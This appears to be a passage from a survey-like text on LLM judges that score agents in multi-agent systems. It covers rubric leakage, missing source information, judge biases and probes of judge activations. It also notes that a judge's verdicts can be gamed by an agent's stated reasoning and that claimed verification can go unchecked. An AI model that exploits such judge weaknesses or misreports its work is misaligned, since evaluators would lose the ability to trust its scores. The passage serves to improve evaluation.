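A judge that is shown the correct answer can mistakenly credit the agent with it, an error called rubric leakage. In one case, an agent was asked to find unusual values in a table of towns and replied that there were none. The rubric listed two, and the judge praised the agent for finding them.

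The 143 cases are only 3.5% of the scores that involved a judge, but there may have been more, because the second judge checked only the scores that the rules had flagged. Of the 143, 124 came from the 12 models that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware with a short context limit. The 30 commercial models produced the other 19, of which 14 were rubric leakage. For developers whose agents run on strong commercial models, the contents of the rubric are therefore a bigger concern than agents stuck in loops.

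To test the audit, experts scored 100 runs. The average difference between their scores and the judge's was 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the audit and 0.049 after it. This reduction of 0.049 is probably larger than usual. A typical set of 100 runs would contain three or four corrected scores, which could lower the average difference by at most 0.04, so this sample must have contained more corrected scores than usual.

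More generally, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that judges' verdicts can depend on an agent's stated reasoning even when its actions are unchanged.

The best protection is to use a program for everything a program can check, such as whether a file exists or a search ran, and leave only the rest to the judge. For example, if the critic writes that it has verified the date on the council website, the trace should contain a visit to that website.

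### Missing information

A judge that hasn't seen an agent's sources can miss real errors, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of the second-floor addition. It also reports errors that don't exist. On answers that contained no errors, the judge made an average of 12.4 false complaints without the source, 7.5 with it, and 20.9 when given passages from a different question. A judge of a multi-agent system could easily receive the wrong material, for instance if the software attaches the search results from another run.

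A judge without sources may rely on what it learned in training. In a test with short factual answers, a judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question and the answer, but only 20% when it was given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark any other answer wrong. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation isn't certain. If it is right, the bias would be a problem when grading search agents, whose job is to find facts that a model doesn't already know.

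Missing information affects some agents' scores more than others'. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lies. Adding the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. In the four-agent system, a judge can tell from the text alone that the critic's review is badly organised, but not that the searcher copied the wrong year. The two agents' scores would then differ in accuracy as well as in what they measure.

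Supplying the source is the main remedy, but the instructions for using it also matter. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, and the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging, however, lowered accuracy on summaries from 70.0% to 66.5%.

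These effects may differ on other tasks. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set.

### Information the verdict leaves out

A judge can also have the information it needs and still give the wrong verdict. In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram reported that the activations of 50 judges contained much better information about people's preferences than the judges' verdicts did. On LLMBar, the verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders, while a probe trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

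The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the better answer in LLMBar is usually the shorter one. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time, and the probe could have learned that rule. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. A probe trained on shuffled labels got only 50.7%, so the activations still contained information beyond those features.

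Across all eight sets of paired answers, the probe improved most on the judge's raw verdict where length alone best predicted the human labels. On JudgeBench, where length was almost useless as a predictor, the probe was right 54.8% of the time and the order-averaged verdict was right 54.5% of the time.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that scored single answers against a rubric, using two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages. Here too, reading the judges' activations did no better than using the scores they gave. Each set had only 80 human scores, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. But they had predicted this result, because a single answer isn't compared with another and so can't be preferred for being longer or coming first. Most intermediate outputs are also scored singly, so probes would probably help more with choosing between two drafts from the solver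 than with scoring the searcher out of 10.

Removing a bias from a judge's activations doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate. Mukherjee and Sitaram identified a direction in the activations that carried information about length. Removing it eliminated the judge's preference for longer answers but didn't improve its agreement with people.

Even an excellent probe of this kind would predict which answer people prefer, because it is trained on human preference labels. Training it to identify which of the critic's reviews changed the solver's answer would require labels from runs in which someone had removed or replaced the review.
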